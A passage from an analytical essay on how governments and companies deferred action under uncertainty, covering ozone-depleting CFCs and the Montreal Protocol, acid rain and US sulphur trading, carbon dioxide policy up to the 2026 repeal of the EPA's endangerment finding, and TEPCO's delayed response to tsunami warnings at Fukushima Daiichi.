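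The long wait had also slowed the search for alternatives. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but largely stopped around 1981, when regulation no longer seemed likely. Substitutes would have cost more than CFCs, so no customer had a reason to buy them while CFCs remained legal. Good substitutes were therefore unlikely to appear if regulation had to wait for them.

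### The ozone hole

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley station since the 1950s. In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues reported in *Nature* that the ozone above the station was now thinning every spring. By October 1984 the loss had reached about 40 percent. Eight months before that, the Academy had forecast an eventual loss of 2 to 4 percent. The Academy's figure was a global average rather than a measure of one region in one season, but no model had predicted a loss like the one at Halley.

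Satellite measurements showed that the thinning covered all of Antarctica. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, and 100 units would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground level. They count any area below 220 units as part of the hole. Nobody had observed a reading that low before 1979. The lowest reading fell from 194 units in 1979 to 173 in 1982 and 124 in 1985, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026). Most of this decline therefore took place during the second deferral.

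The forecasts had missed the hole partly because many models treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no poles. They also included only reactions between gases, while the damage over Antarctica depends on clouds. The United Nations' Ozone Secretariat explains that a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps air over the continent in winter, and the air becomes cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate normally keep most of the chlorine away from ozone, which is why chlorine nitrate had made the 1976 forecast less alarming. But the two react with each other on the surface of the cloud particles and release the chlorine in a form that sunlight splits easily. When the sun returns in spring, the chlorine destroys ozone within weeks.

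In 1985 scientists did not know what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. In June 1986 two groups proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying ozone through reactions on polar clouds, but others argued that changing air currents had carried the ozone away or that the solar cycle was responsible. If either of the others had been right, cutting CFCs would have done little for Antarctica. In August and September 1987 a research aircraft flew into the hole and found high levels of chlorine monoxide where ozone was low. NASA announced the first results on 30 September, two weeks after governments had signed a treaty in Montreal to limit CFCs.

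### The Montreal Protocol

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to do research and share information, but they could not agree on any limits on CFCs. Only two and a half years later, they agreed to halve CFC production, although the most important scientific question was still open.

The court order is part of the explanation. It required the EPA to decide whether to regulate, and in June 1987 Colson warned that a decision to do nothing would not survive a legal challenge, given what the agency had already put on record. American producers thus faced possible domestic rules that their foreign competitors would escape. NJIT's timeline shows how quickly their position shifted. In June 1986, manufacturers said that safe substitutes might be possible for a high enough price. That September, their main lobby accepted limits on growth, and DuPont said it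 would call for worldwide limits on production.

The ozone hole's contribution is harder to judge. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later argued that it played little part in the talks because nobody could yet explain it. It may still have mattered a great deal outside the talks, because ministers and voters were now worrying about an observed loss of ozone rather than a predicted one.

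The United States first proposed a 95 percent cut in CFCs and later settled for 50 percent. Under the Montreal Protocol, signed on 16 September 1987, industrial countries would reduce production and imports of the main CFCs to half of their 1986 levels by 1998. They would freeze production of halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers, in 1992. Developing countries received an extra ten years. The signatories were acting on a theory from 1974 and a forecast of gradual global ozone loss, but the treaty came late, since a hole had already opened over Antarctica.

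The Montreal Protocol's most important provision was probably its procedure for revising the controls. The parties had to review them in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using the latest scientific, technical and economic evidence. They could then tighten limits on gases already covered without negotiating a new treaty, so they did not need to know in 1987 how large a cut would be enough. By 1990 scientists had tied the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs, and the parties agreed to end CFC production by 2000. In 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. These deadlines applied to industrial countries, and the rest had later ones.

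These faster dates were practical because substitutes had arrived. Chemical companies had dropped their work on substitutes but resumed it once the Protocol guaranteed a market. Some of the new gases also damaged ozone slightly, and the parties later restricted those too. Others, the hydrofluorocarbons, did not damage the ozone layer but warmed the climate strongly. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to reduce them as well, which should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Regulating with incomplete knowledge had a side effect, and the regular reviews let governments correct it.

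### The world avoided and the recovery

In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated a world in which nobody had ever restricted these gases and releases had grown by 3 percent a year. Ozone in the simulation was 17 percent below its 1980 level by 2020 and two-thirds below it by 2065. These losses exceed the Academy's 7 percent partly because of differences in chemistry, but also because the Academy assumed that releases would stay at their 1973 level, even though they had been growing by about 10 percent a year. Newman's scenario probably overstates releases, because governments would hardly have let ozone disappear for 80 years without responding. It is best taken as an estimate of the damage that unrestricted releases could have done, rather than of what the 1987 treaty alone prevented.

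Avoiding that world also limited climate change, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases and ultraviolet light damages plants that store carbon. Braun (2023) reported in *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius* that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, put the warming avoided by protecting plants alone at up to 1°C.

The damage will last for most of this century. The 2022 official assessment, the latest published in full, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, but scientists attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex and said the layer was still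 on track to recover later this century, according to CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026).

The Protocol, however, exempts ozone-depleting gases that factories use to make other chemicals, because its drafters expected such uses to decline and to leak very little. Instead, these uses grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 percent of the gas escapes, according to research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The researchers calculate that at current rates these leaks could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. They evidently measure recovery differently from the official assessment, which gives a much earlier date for those latitudes, so the seven-year delay is more informative than the 2073 date.

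### Was the Academy's calculation sound?

The 1976 committee calculated the harm from waiting without knowing about the reactions that would do the worst damage. It put the harm at "no more than" one-sixth of 1 percent, but that limit held only if its model of the atmosphere was right. Its own chemists had warned that they might have missed an essential reaction, so the wording was too strong.

The conclusion largely holds despite the error. If the eventual loss had been 20 percent instead of 7, the same calculation would have put the extra ozone loss from a two-year delay at about half of 1 percent. The committee also found that cutting releases in 1979 instead of 1977 would change the amount of CFCs in the air by at most a tenth of what was already there, a result that does not depend on ozone chemistry. That much extra gas might have made the Antarctic hole appear slightly earlier or grow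 somewhat deeper, but it would not have determined whether a hole formed.

The committee could not calculate the chance that a small addition would push some part of the atmosphere past a threshold, and a global average hid the possibility of severe ozone loss in one place. Both were reasons to keep the wait short, as the committee did, and to monitor the atmosphere directly for surprises. Routine measurements at a remote station finally showed that the models were wrong. The measurement programme was inexpensive and had begun long before anyone suspected CFCs.

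The larger mistake was to apply an estimate of the harm from a two-year delay to delays of any length. The calculation assumed that world releases would halve in 1979, but they did not halve until the 1990s. The United States met the deadline for spray cans but let its proposal for the other uses lapse, while Britain quoted the request for research but left out its date. In formal models of when to wait, the value of a delay depends on what happens when it ends, and in 1976 only the Academy's committee had said when the delay should end.

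## Acid rain and climate change: research programmes in place of limits

In June 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed the Energy Security Act, which aimed to replace imported oil with up to 2 million barrels a day of synthetic fuel, much of it made from coal. Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which acidifies rain, and carbon dioxide, which warms the climate. The act also ordered a ten-year research programme on acid rain and a study of carbon dioxide by the National Academy of Sciences.

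William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, led major reviews of acid rain and climate change during Ronald Reagan's first term. In June 1983 his White House panel on acid rain recommended cutting sulphur emissions without waiting for more research. Four months later his National Academy of Sciences committee on carbon dioxide recommended more research and no near-term change in energy policy. Congress set a firm limit on sulphur emissions in 1990 but has never set one on carbon dioxide.

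### The acid rain programme

Sulphur dioxide from power stations turns into sulphuric acid in the air and can travel hundreds of kilometres before it falls. The Swedish soil scientist Svante Odén warned in 1967 that smoke from abroad was acidifying Scandinavian lakes. In 1974 the ecologists Gene Likens and Herbert Bormann reported that rain over much of the north-eastern United States had a pH of about 4, some forty times as acidic as rain in clean air. Acidic water washes aluminium out of the soil, and the aluminium damages the gills of fish. Carl Schofield of Cornell University surveyed 217 high-altitude lakes in New York's Adirondack Mountains and found that about half had a pH below 5, and that nine in ten of those held no fish.

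The National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program, which Congress created in 1980, spent more than $500 million over the decade. Its scientists sampled rain, surveyed lakes and forests, and modelled how pollution moved. The research had an end date, but the law did not require anyone to decide on limits then, so the deferral itself had no time limit.

The Reagan administration wanted to see the research results before it imposed limits, and some of the gaps in the evidence it pointed to were real. Scientists could not say which power stations were acidifying which lakes, or how quickly the damage was spreading. Some also suspected that the air did not contain enough of the chemicals needed to turn all the sulphur dioxide into acid, in which case halving emissions might reduce the acid by much less than half. Controls would cost billions of dollars a year, mostly in the coal-burning Midwest,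 while much of the benefit would go to the Northeast and Canada.

An Academy committee under the chemist Jack Calvert largely settled the question about proportions in June 1983. It found that acid deposition over eastern North America as a whole would probably fall roughly in proportion to emissions, but the committee still could not link individual sources to individual lakes.

Nierenberg's panel of nine scientists gave its first advice the same month. It warned that the damage might become irreversible if the government waited for definitive knowledge. The panel worried particularly about soil microbes, which recycle nutrients for plants, and recommended starting with the cheapest emissions cuts.

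William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, drew up a modest programme of cuts that autumn. David Stockman, the budget director, opposed it as too expensive, and in January 1984 Reagan asked for double the research funding instead. The panel's full report came out later that year. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway wrote in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that Nierenberg and the White House science office had changed its summary after the members approved it, making the case for action look weaker. The report still included the panel's recommendation to begin cutting emissions.

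### The 1990 limit on sulphur

In 1983 two members of Congress, Henry Waxman and Gerry Sikorski, proposed to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons a year. Their bill would have made the 50 largest emitters install scrubbers, which remove the gas from smoke with a spray of wet limestone. It failed, as did many others in the 1980s. The politics changed in 1989, when George Mitchell of Maine, a state downwind of the Midwest's power stations, replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as the Senate's Democratic leader. President George H. W. Bush, who had campaigned on the environment, proposed a law that June and signed the Clean Air Act Amendments in November 1990.

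The amendments aimed for a cut of 10 million tons from the 1980 level, the same amount as the 1983 bill. They differed in letting companies choose how to achieve it:

1. The limits applied to 110 of the dirtiest power stations from 1995 and to nearly all sizeable fossil-fuel stations from 2000.
2. The EPA gave each station free allowances, mostly according to how much fuel it had burned in the past. Each allowance permitted one ton of sulphur dioxide, and the yearly total would eventually fall to 8.95 million.
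3. Instruments in the chimneys measured emissions continuously. At the end of the year, a company had to hand in one allowance for every ton.
4. A company with spare allowances could sell them or save them. One that fell short paid $2,000 per ton and had to make up the difference the next year.

Suppose one power station can remove a ton of sulphur for $150 and another for $500. A rule that orders each to remove a ton costs them $650 in total. If they can trade, the first removes two tons for $300 and sells its spare allowance to the second for, say, $320. Both are better off than under the rule, and emissions are no higher.

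Forecasts of the allowance price ranged from several hundred dollars to about $1,500 a ton, but for most of the 1990s allowances sold for between $70 and $210. Lauraine Chestnut and David Mills estimated in 2005 that the whole acid rain programme, including its separate rules on nitrogen oxides, would cost about $3 billion a year by 2010, less than half of what analysts had forecast in 1990. Power stations cut their emissions to the final cap in 2007, three years early.

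Only part of the saving came from trading. Congress had deregulated the railways in 1980, which made it cheap to carry low-sulphur coal from Wyoming to the Midwest. Some power stations would have switched to it under almost any rule, but a law requiring scrubbers would have kept many of them from saving money that way.

### How much the research mattered

The Senate passed its bill in April 1990 and the House followed in May, before the research programme had published its final assessment. An interim report in 1987 had damaged the programme's reputation. The report counted a lake as acidic only if its pH was 5 or lower, although some fish suffer at higher values, and its summary suggested that the damage from acid rain was minor. Many scientists and the Canadian government objected, and the programme's director, Lawrence Kulp, resigned.

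The final assessment found that about 4 percent of the lakes in the surveyed regions were acidic. Acid rain was harming red spruce at high altitudes, but the researchers did not find a general decline of forests. Opponents thought these results made the new law look excessive. Edward Rubin, Lester Lave and Granger Morgan, who studied the programme in 1991, concluded that it had produced good science but done little to help Congress decide.

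The programme did make one practical contribution, an inventory of emissions in 1985. The 1990 law used it to share out allowances, which required knowing how much sulphur each power station emitted, and this information proved more useful than an exact account of the damage.

Waiting probably improved the law's design. Legislation in 1983 would have forced companies to buy expensive equipment. By 1990 the EPA had tested trading by letting refiners exchange lead credits during the phase-out of leaded petrol. But the improvement came from economists and experience with other pollutants, not from the evidence the administration said it was waiting for. Congress could also have set a limit in 1984 and let companies trade later.

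The delay also harmed people's health, which received little attention in the debate over lakes and forests. Sulphur dioxide also forms fine particles that people inhale. In 1984 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that such pollution might kill about 50,000 people a year in the United States and Canada, though its range started at zero. In 1993 a study of six American cities gave much stronger evidence of the danger. Chestnut and Mills put the programme's benefits in 2010 at about $122 billion, mostly from better health. That figure depends heavily on the value they placed on each life saved, but the benefits would far exceed the cost even at a much lower value.

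The panel's fear of lasting damage also had some basis. In 1996 Likens and two colleagues reported that acid rain had stripped so much calcium from the soil of a New Hampshire forest that the forest's streams were recovering only slowly, even though the rain had become less acidic.

### What the Academy advised on carbon dioxide

In 1979 the meteorologist Jule Charney led a small Academy group that asked how much the planet would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. It estimated 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming, most likely about 3°C. The group looked for a neglected effect that could make the warming negligible and did not find one. Its members also thought the oceans might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by several decades. In that case, more warming would already be on the way by the time anyone could measure a large change. Verner Suomi, who chaired the Academy's climate board,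 warned in the foreword to the group's report that a wait-and-see policy might mean waiting until it was too late.

Charney's group recommended no policy, and other scientists advised against immediate limits. The JASON defence advisers predicted in 1979 that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the world by 2 to 3°C, but thought it too early for "far-reaching actions". In 1980 an Academy panel under the economist Thomas Schelling wrote, "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop." *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) quotes both statements. Schelling's panel expressed the option value of waiting as a forecast that later events could test.

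Congress gave the Academy three years for its larger study, but the money arrived almost a year late. Nierenberg's committee published *Changing Climate* in October 1983. Its economists, William Nordhaus and Gary Yohe, expected carbon dioxide to reach about double its earlier level around 2070. Older projections, which assumed that fossil fuel use would keep growing by 4.3 percent a year, had put the doubling at 2035. The oceanographer Roger Revelle predicted the sea would rise by about 70 centimetres over the next century. Experts on detection thought the temperature record did not yet confirm an effect of carbon dioxide.

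The committee was "deeply concerned" about such changes and warned that people might "get into trouble in ways that we have barely imagined". But it advised the government to expand research, including on alternative fuels, and did not recommend an early move away from fossil fuels. It suggested that other greenhouse gases might be easier to control first, and the Montreal Protocol soon limited one group of them, CFCs.

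Two days before the Academy released *Changing Climate*, the EPA published a more alarming report that predicted more than 5°C of warming by 2100. Its staff calculated that even a ban on coal and shale oil starting in 2000 would reduce this only to about 3.5°C, and they considered such a ban politically and economically impossible. They recommended preparing for a warmer climate. The Reagan administration used *Changing Climate* to argue that the EPA's forecast was exaggerated.

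### The dispute over *Changing Climate*

In 2008 Oreskes, Conway and Matthew Shindell argued that Nierenberg had used the report to play down a problem that worried his colleagues. In their account, scientists were beginning to agree by 1980 that the world should limit carbon dioxide. The physical scientists on the committee described serious changes, but Schelling expected these to come after the decision-makers' lifetimes and assumed that societies could largely adapt. The historians thought the summary adopted the economists' outlook, partly because of Nierenberg's politics. They also said the committee ignored a review by the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who complained that the draft gave the impression of "let's cool it".

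Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel replied two years later. Nicolas Nierenberg and Victoria Tschinkel are William Nierenberg's children, so they had a personal interest, but they supported their case with minutes and letters. Economists sat on the committee because Congress had asked for an economic and social assessment. Another member of the team, Jesse Ausubel, wrote most of the long summary, and the records contain no objection to it from any member. Most of the outside reviewers thought the draft was balanced. Of the two who objected strongly, Weinberg wanted it to promote nuclear power, and the other thought it should have done more to calm public fears.

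Nierenberg and colleagues are more convincing than their critics in arguing that Nierenberg did not impose a summary that his colleagues rejected. They also show that none of the main official reports of the period called for early limits on carbon dioxide. However, they could not find the exact draft that the reviewers read or the committee's answers to the reviews, so their work cannot show how much the criticism changed the text.

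Oreskes and her colleagues have a stronger case when they question the report's emphasis. The same findings could have supported a more urgent summary, because a slow ocean response is a reason to act before the damage is visible. Even if the committee reflected the science of its day, it could have given better advice. It had options between research alone and a rapid end to fossil fuels. Nordhaus and his colleagues had modelled carbon taxes, and a small tax would have been easy to reverse if the danger had turned out to be slight. Neither the committee nor the administration named a finding or event that would oblige the government to act.

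Schelling's forecast came only partly true. Scientists learned a great deal about whether humans were warming the planet, and by 1995 the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had reported a "discernible human influence". They made much slower progress on how sensitive the climate was to carbon dioxide. The IPCC was still using Charney's range of 1.5 to 4.5°C in 2013 and narrowed its likely range to 2.5 to 4°C only in 2021. Over the same four decades, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air rose by almost a quarter.

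### The argument over timing

In the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (1992), governments agreed to keep greenhouse gases below a level that would cause dangerous interference with the climate, but did not say what that level was. Industrial countries accepted the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but the United States had refused to sign a binding target. Its emissions were about 15 percent higher in 2000 than in 1990.

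By then the argument for delay rested less on doubts about the science than on cost. In 1996 Tom Wigley, Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds compared different routes to the same eventual concentration of carbon dioxide. They argued in *Nature* that emissions could follow their expected growth for some years and then fall more steeply, and gave four reasons why this would be cheaper:

- Power stations and factories last for decades, and it costs less to replace them when they wear out than to scrap them early.
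- Low-carbon technology was likely to become cheaper.
- Money can earn a return before it is needed. At 5 percent interest, $23 invested today will pay a $100 bill in 30 years.
- Oceans and plants have longer to absorb carbon dioxide that people emit early, so the world can emit somewhat more in total and still meet the target.

Wigley and his colleagues said that their results did not justify doing nothing. The later cuts depended on research into new technology and on replacing worn-out equipment with cleaner equipment. They also noted that the slower route would bring somewhat more warming in the meantime.

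Minh Ha-Duong, Michael Grubb and Jean-Charles Hourcade replied in *Nature* in 1997. They agreed that replacing equipment quickly is expensive, but saw this as a reason to start early. In their model, the cost of a cut in emissions depended on its speed as well as its size, and the safe concentration of carbon dioxide was still unknown. Gradual early cuts would insure a country against having to change its whole energy system in a rush if the safe level proved to be low. Other economists added that technology does not become cheaper by itself, since companies improve what they can sell. Each new coal plant or motorway also creates workers, owners and customers who depend on it, an effect that Gregory Unruh named "carbon lock-in" in 2000.

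The later history of solar power supports the reply. Wigley and his colleagues were right that cheaper technology would lower the cost of later cuts, but solar panels became about 90 percent cheaper in the 2010s largely because Germany, China and other countries had created a market for them instead of waiting. American energy policy in the 1990s did not meet their conditions either. Federal spending on energy research had fallen sharply since 1980 and stayed low, and companies had no carbon limit to consider when they built new plants.

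### The endangerment finding

Environmental organisations next tried to end the deferral through the courts. In 1999 a group of them asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, saying that it lacked the authority and that regulation would in any case be unwise while the science was uncertain.

The Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), by five votes to four. It held that greenhouse gases were air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, so the EPA had to apply the endangerment test that Congress wrote after the litigation over leaded petrol. The agency could no longer refuse to judge the evidence merely because some doubts remained, but only if the uncertainty was so profound that no reasoned judgement was possible.

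In December 2009, thirty years after Charney's report, the EPA published its endangerment finding, in which it concluded that six greenhouse gases threatened health and welfare. The finding allowed the agency to set standards for vehicles and later for power stations. In the same year the House of Representatives narrowly passed a cap-and-trade bill for carbon dioxide, modelled partly on the sulphur programme, but the Senate never voted on it. Federal limits therefore rested on the EPA's reading of an older law, and a later administration could try to reverse that reading without Congress.

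The Trump administration proposed rescinding the EPA's endangerment finding on greenhouse gases in August 2025. According to a timeline from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, the EPA at first argued that climate science was too uncertain to support the finding. It relied on a report by five scientists whom the Department of Energy had chosen. In January 2026 a federal court ruled that the department had broken the law requiring advisory committees to be open and balanced.

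The EPA issued the final repeal on 12 February 2026, mainly on legal grounds, as Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* explains. The agency now argued that the Clean Air Act did not let it regulate vehicles to address global climate change, and that cutting their emissions would be costly and futile. New findings about the climate would not resolve its main objection, so the repeal does not merely defer regulation until more evidence arrives.

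The repeal removed all federal greenhouse gas standards for road vehicles. Health and environmental groups sued in February, and 24 states followed in March. AP's *Public health, green groups sue EPA over repeal of rule* (2026) reports that courts had rejected every earlier challenge to the finding. Harvard EELP's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) notes that Congress never rejected the authority the EPA claimed in 2009 and built on it in later laws. But the Supreme Court is more conservative than it was in 2007 and has since narrowed the EPA's powers over power stations. If the Court accepts the agency's reading, future administrations will not be able to regulate greenhouse gases under the act either.

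The repeal took effect in April 2026 and remains in force during the litigation. A group of young people asked the appeals court in Washington to suspend it, estimating that the less efficient cars sold during the case could add 942 million metric tons of carbon dioxide (Guillén, 2026, *Youth seek to block EPA repeal of climate endangerment finding*). The court refused on 5 October (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Nix Of GHG Endangerment Finding*). In November the EPA also repealed most of its greenhouse gas limits for power stations, relying partly on the earlier repeal (The Ritz Herald, *EPA Finalizes Repeal of Most Power Plant Greenhouse Gas Rules*).

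### Why only one deferral ended in lasting limits

The sulphur programme began with 110 American power stations, and the EPA could require a measuring instrument in each chimney. Carbon dioxide comes from almost every vehicle, furnace and factory in the world. The United States produced less than a quarter of the total in 1990, so American limits alone could not solve the problem. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that did not also bind developing countries.

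Sulphur was also much cheaper to control than carbon dioxide. A power station could install a scrubber or buy coal with less sulphur, and otherwise keep running as before. In 1990 nobody sold an affordable device that removed carbon dioxide from a chimney, so large cuts meant burning less fuel.

Acid rain visibly damaged particular places that were represented in the US Senate. Anglers in the Adirondacks could see that the fish had gone, and Canada complained about the problem for a decade. Charney's report, by contrast, described a warming that scientists could not yet detect and that would mostly harm people in other countries or not yet born.

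Climate change is harder to reverse than acid rain, which should have led governments to limit carbon dioxide before sulphur dioxide. Sulphur dioxide leaves the air within days, so rain becomes less acidic soon after emissions fall, even if soils recover slowly. Much of the carbon dioxide emitted stays in the air for centuries, which made waiting more dangerous. This persistence also meant that a politician who imposed limits would face the political consequences long before anyone saw the benefit.

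The number of emitters and the cost of replacing fossil fuels probably did more to prevent a limit on carbon dioxide than the climate's slow recovery did. The ozone layer also recovers slowly, yet governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, when a small number of companies made those gases and could develop substitutes.

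## The tsunami risk at Fukushima, 2002 to 2013

In July 2002 a committee of Japanese government seismologists warned that an earthquake causing a large tsunami could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, a deep furrow in the seabed off the north-east coast, where the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station stood. Unlike a decision to limit carbon dioxide, the decision on how to respond to this warning involved one regulator and one company. The first evidence the regulator needed was a calculation, which took about three months when it was later done.

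The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) opened the station's six reactors between 1971 and 1979. Nuclear fuel stays hot after a reactor shuts down, so electric pumps must keep cooling it. If the grid failed, the station relied on diesel generators, most of them on the ground floors or in the basements of buildings 10 metres above sea level. The original permit assumed a tsunami of no more than 3.122 metres, according to the Supreme Court of Japan's 2022 judgment on the state's liability.

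### What the 2002 evaluation said

The committee focused on "tsunami earthquakes", in which the fault slips unusually slowly, so people feel little shaking but the tsunami is large. It counted three since 1600 in the strip beside the trench, two off Sanriku in the north (1611 and 1896) and one off Boso, near Tokyo (1677). It knew of none off Fukushima, but it treated the whole strip as one zone because one plate slides under the other at a similar angle and depth along its entire length.

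Three earthquakes in 400 years is an average of 0.225 every 30 years. If they strike at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − e^(−0.225), or about 20 percent, the figure the committee published. For any particular stretch about 200 kilometres long, such as the one off Fukushima, the committee put the 30-year chance at about 6 percent, or roughly one earthquake every 500 years.

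Some seismologists doubted the evaluation's count of past earthquakes and the zone it used. A Tokyo High Court judgment of June 2025 sets out their reasons. The 1611 tsunami might have come from an undersea landslide or from a source off Hokkaido, and the 1677 earthquake might have struck closer to land. Two researchers argued in 2003 that a slow earthquake might cause a large tsunami only where soft sediment had piled up in the trench, as it had off Sanriku but not further south. The chairman of the subcommittee that drafted the evaluation had also voiced concern that counting fewer earthquakes would lower the probability and weaken the warning.

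The Cabinet Office, which coordinated disaster planning, would have preferred not to publish the evaluation, but accepted publication with a sentence in the preface about the lack of data. In March 2003 the seismologists' organisation graded its confidence in the location and probability of such an earthquake as C, or "slightly low", on a scale from A to D.

In 2004 a civil engineering panel asked six seismologists to assign weights to two views. On average they gave 60 percent to the view that a tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere in the zone and 40 percent to the view that it could strike only where one had struck before. Two of the six gave the first view 100 percent, and two gave it only 30 percent. The evaluation was a credible early warning, but it did not reflect a consensus among seismologists.

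### How the regulator responded

On 5 August 2002 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, asked TEPCO to calculate how high a tsunami from such an earthquake would reach at Fukushima Daiichi. A TEPCO engineer resisted for about 40 minutes, and they agreed that he would first find out how the committee had reached its view. He asked a member, who said there had been disagreement. TEPCO then told NISA that it would treat the evaluation as one possibility in a long-term study of tsunami probabilities. NISA did not object or set a deadline for an answer.

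TEPCO could point to an existing standard, a method for calculating tsunami heights at nuclear plants that a subcommittee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published in February 2002. The method assumed no earthquake near the trench off Fukushima. Seventeen of the subcommittee's 29 members worked for power companies, their affiliates or their contractors. In *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (NAIIC, 2012), the commission that Japan's parliament appointed after the accident called the companies' involvement improper. The Tokyo High Court, however, found no evidence of bias and noted that the American nuclear regulator had ranked the method among the most advanced in the world.

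The calculation was worth doing in 2002, even though the seismologists' doubts were a good reason not to order a sea wall. It would have cost little and shown whether the scientific dispute mattered for this plant.

### The 15.7-metre wave

In September 2006 the government adopted new earthquake guidelines, and NISA told operators to check their plants against them. The guidelines required a plant to survive a tsunami that was extremely rare but could reasonably be expected during its working life. TEPCO's civil engineers concluded that they could no longer leave out the 2002 evaluation, partly because one of the experts who would review their work strongly supported it. In January 2008 they commissioned the calculation that NISA had asked for more than five years earlier.

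A TEPCO affiliate modelled the fault that had caused the 1896 tsunami as if it lay off Fukushima, and varied its details to find the worst case for the plant. The highest simulated wave reached 15.707 metres on the south side of the site.

| Level at Units 1 to 4 | Metres above sea level |
|---|---|
| Tsunami assumed in the original permit | 3.1 |
| Seawater pumps | 4 |
| Tsunami under the civil engineers' 2002 method | 5.7 (6.1 after an update in 2009) |
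| 2008 calculation, east side | 9.3 |
| Ground at the main buildings | 10 |
| 2008 calculation, south side | 15.7 |
| Highest flooding near the buildings in March 2011 | about 15.5 |

On 10 June 2008 the engineers presented the result to Sakae Muto, deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division. They said keeping the water out would take a wall about 10 metres high on ground that was already 10 metres above sea level, or a lower wall and an offshore breakwater. When Muto asked about the evidence, they replied that the evaluation gave no clear grounds for expecting such an earthquake off Fukushima, but that scientists could not rule one out.

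In July Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question before TEPCO built anything. In a paper for other power companies, TEPCO's engineers wrote that they expected the society to revise its method in about three years. Until then, TEPCO would use the old method for NISA's review but carry out whatever measures were feasible. By March 2011 it had taken no measures against a tsunami higher than the plant's 10-metre ground level.

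None of the academics TEPCO consulted that autumn opposed the plan, and several thought the evaluation exaggerated the danger. Someone at the Japan Atomic Power Company, which ran the Tokai Daini plant further down the coast, asked in a meeting whether it was all right to put the matter off like this. The company accepted TEPCO's plan, but it also raised an embankment with soil left over from other works and fitted flood doors and shutters, finishing in September 2009.

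### A review without a firm deadline

TEPCO's final report on Fukushima Daiichi was due in June 2009. TEPCO submitted interim reports on the reactors but left the plant's tsunami defences for the final report. According to NAIIC, TEPCO moved the deadline to January 2016 on its own. NISA knew that the work was late and did not insist on a date.

NISA had reason to see the weakness even without the 2002 evaluation. NAIIC found that since 2006 both the regulator and TEPCO had known that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. NISA also knew that TEPCO had made no preparations for this, but gave it no specific instructions. At a meeting with TEPCO's top executives in February 2009, a senior manager mentioned that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible, but nobody asked who these people were or why they thought so.

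TEPCO gave NISA the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate on 7 March 2011, nearly three years after receiving it and four days before the tsunami struck. Until then, NISA had deferred a decision without seeing this estimate, the most important number.

### Rare floods over a plant's life

If a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a flood that would wreck its emergency power, its chance of avoiding such a flood for 40 years is 0.999 multiplied by itself 40 times, or 96.1 percent. The chance of at least one flood in that time is therefore 3.9 percent. At an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, it would be 0.4 percent. A country with 20 such plants on separate coasts, each facing the 1 in 1,000 risk, would have about a 55 percent chance of at least one flood in 40 years.

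TEPCO's own estimates differed about tenfold. A study it received in December 2004 put the yearly chance of a 10-metre tsunami at Unit 4 slightly below 1 in 100,000. A second study, received just after the accident, put it slightly below 1 in 10,000. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency's target for existing reactors was a chance of severe core damage of no more than about 1 in 10,000 per year of operation, from all causes combined.

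The table multiplies these chances by 13.3 trillion yen, a court's estimate of what the accident cost TEPCO. It assumes every such flood would cause a similar accident, and leaves out interest and non-financial harm.

| Chance per year | Chance in 40 years | Expected loss in 40 years | Expected loss in a three-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.9% | 520 billion yen | 40 billion yen |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 53 billion yen | 4 billion yen |
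| 1 in 100,000 | 0.04% | 5 billion yen | 0.4 billion yen |

A company that cannot tell which row it is in has a reason to study the question first if its only choice is between a huge sea wall and nothing. But it can also install watertight doors and put a generator on higher ground. If these measures stopped only half of such floods from damaging a reactor, they would be worth up to about 27 billion yen over 40 years, even at 1 in 10,000. They also take much less time to install than a wall, so they would reduce the risk during the study. The company can therefore protect its emergency power now and wait for better evidence before deciding on the wall.

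Small differences in height seem to have mattered in 2011. Unit 3's battery panel was on a mezzanine level of the basement and did not flood, which gave the reactor about 35 more hours of cooling. Units 5 and 6 stood on ground 3 metres higher than the other units. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 kept working, and both reactors avoided core damage.

### The accident and the new rules

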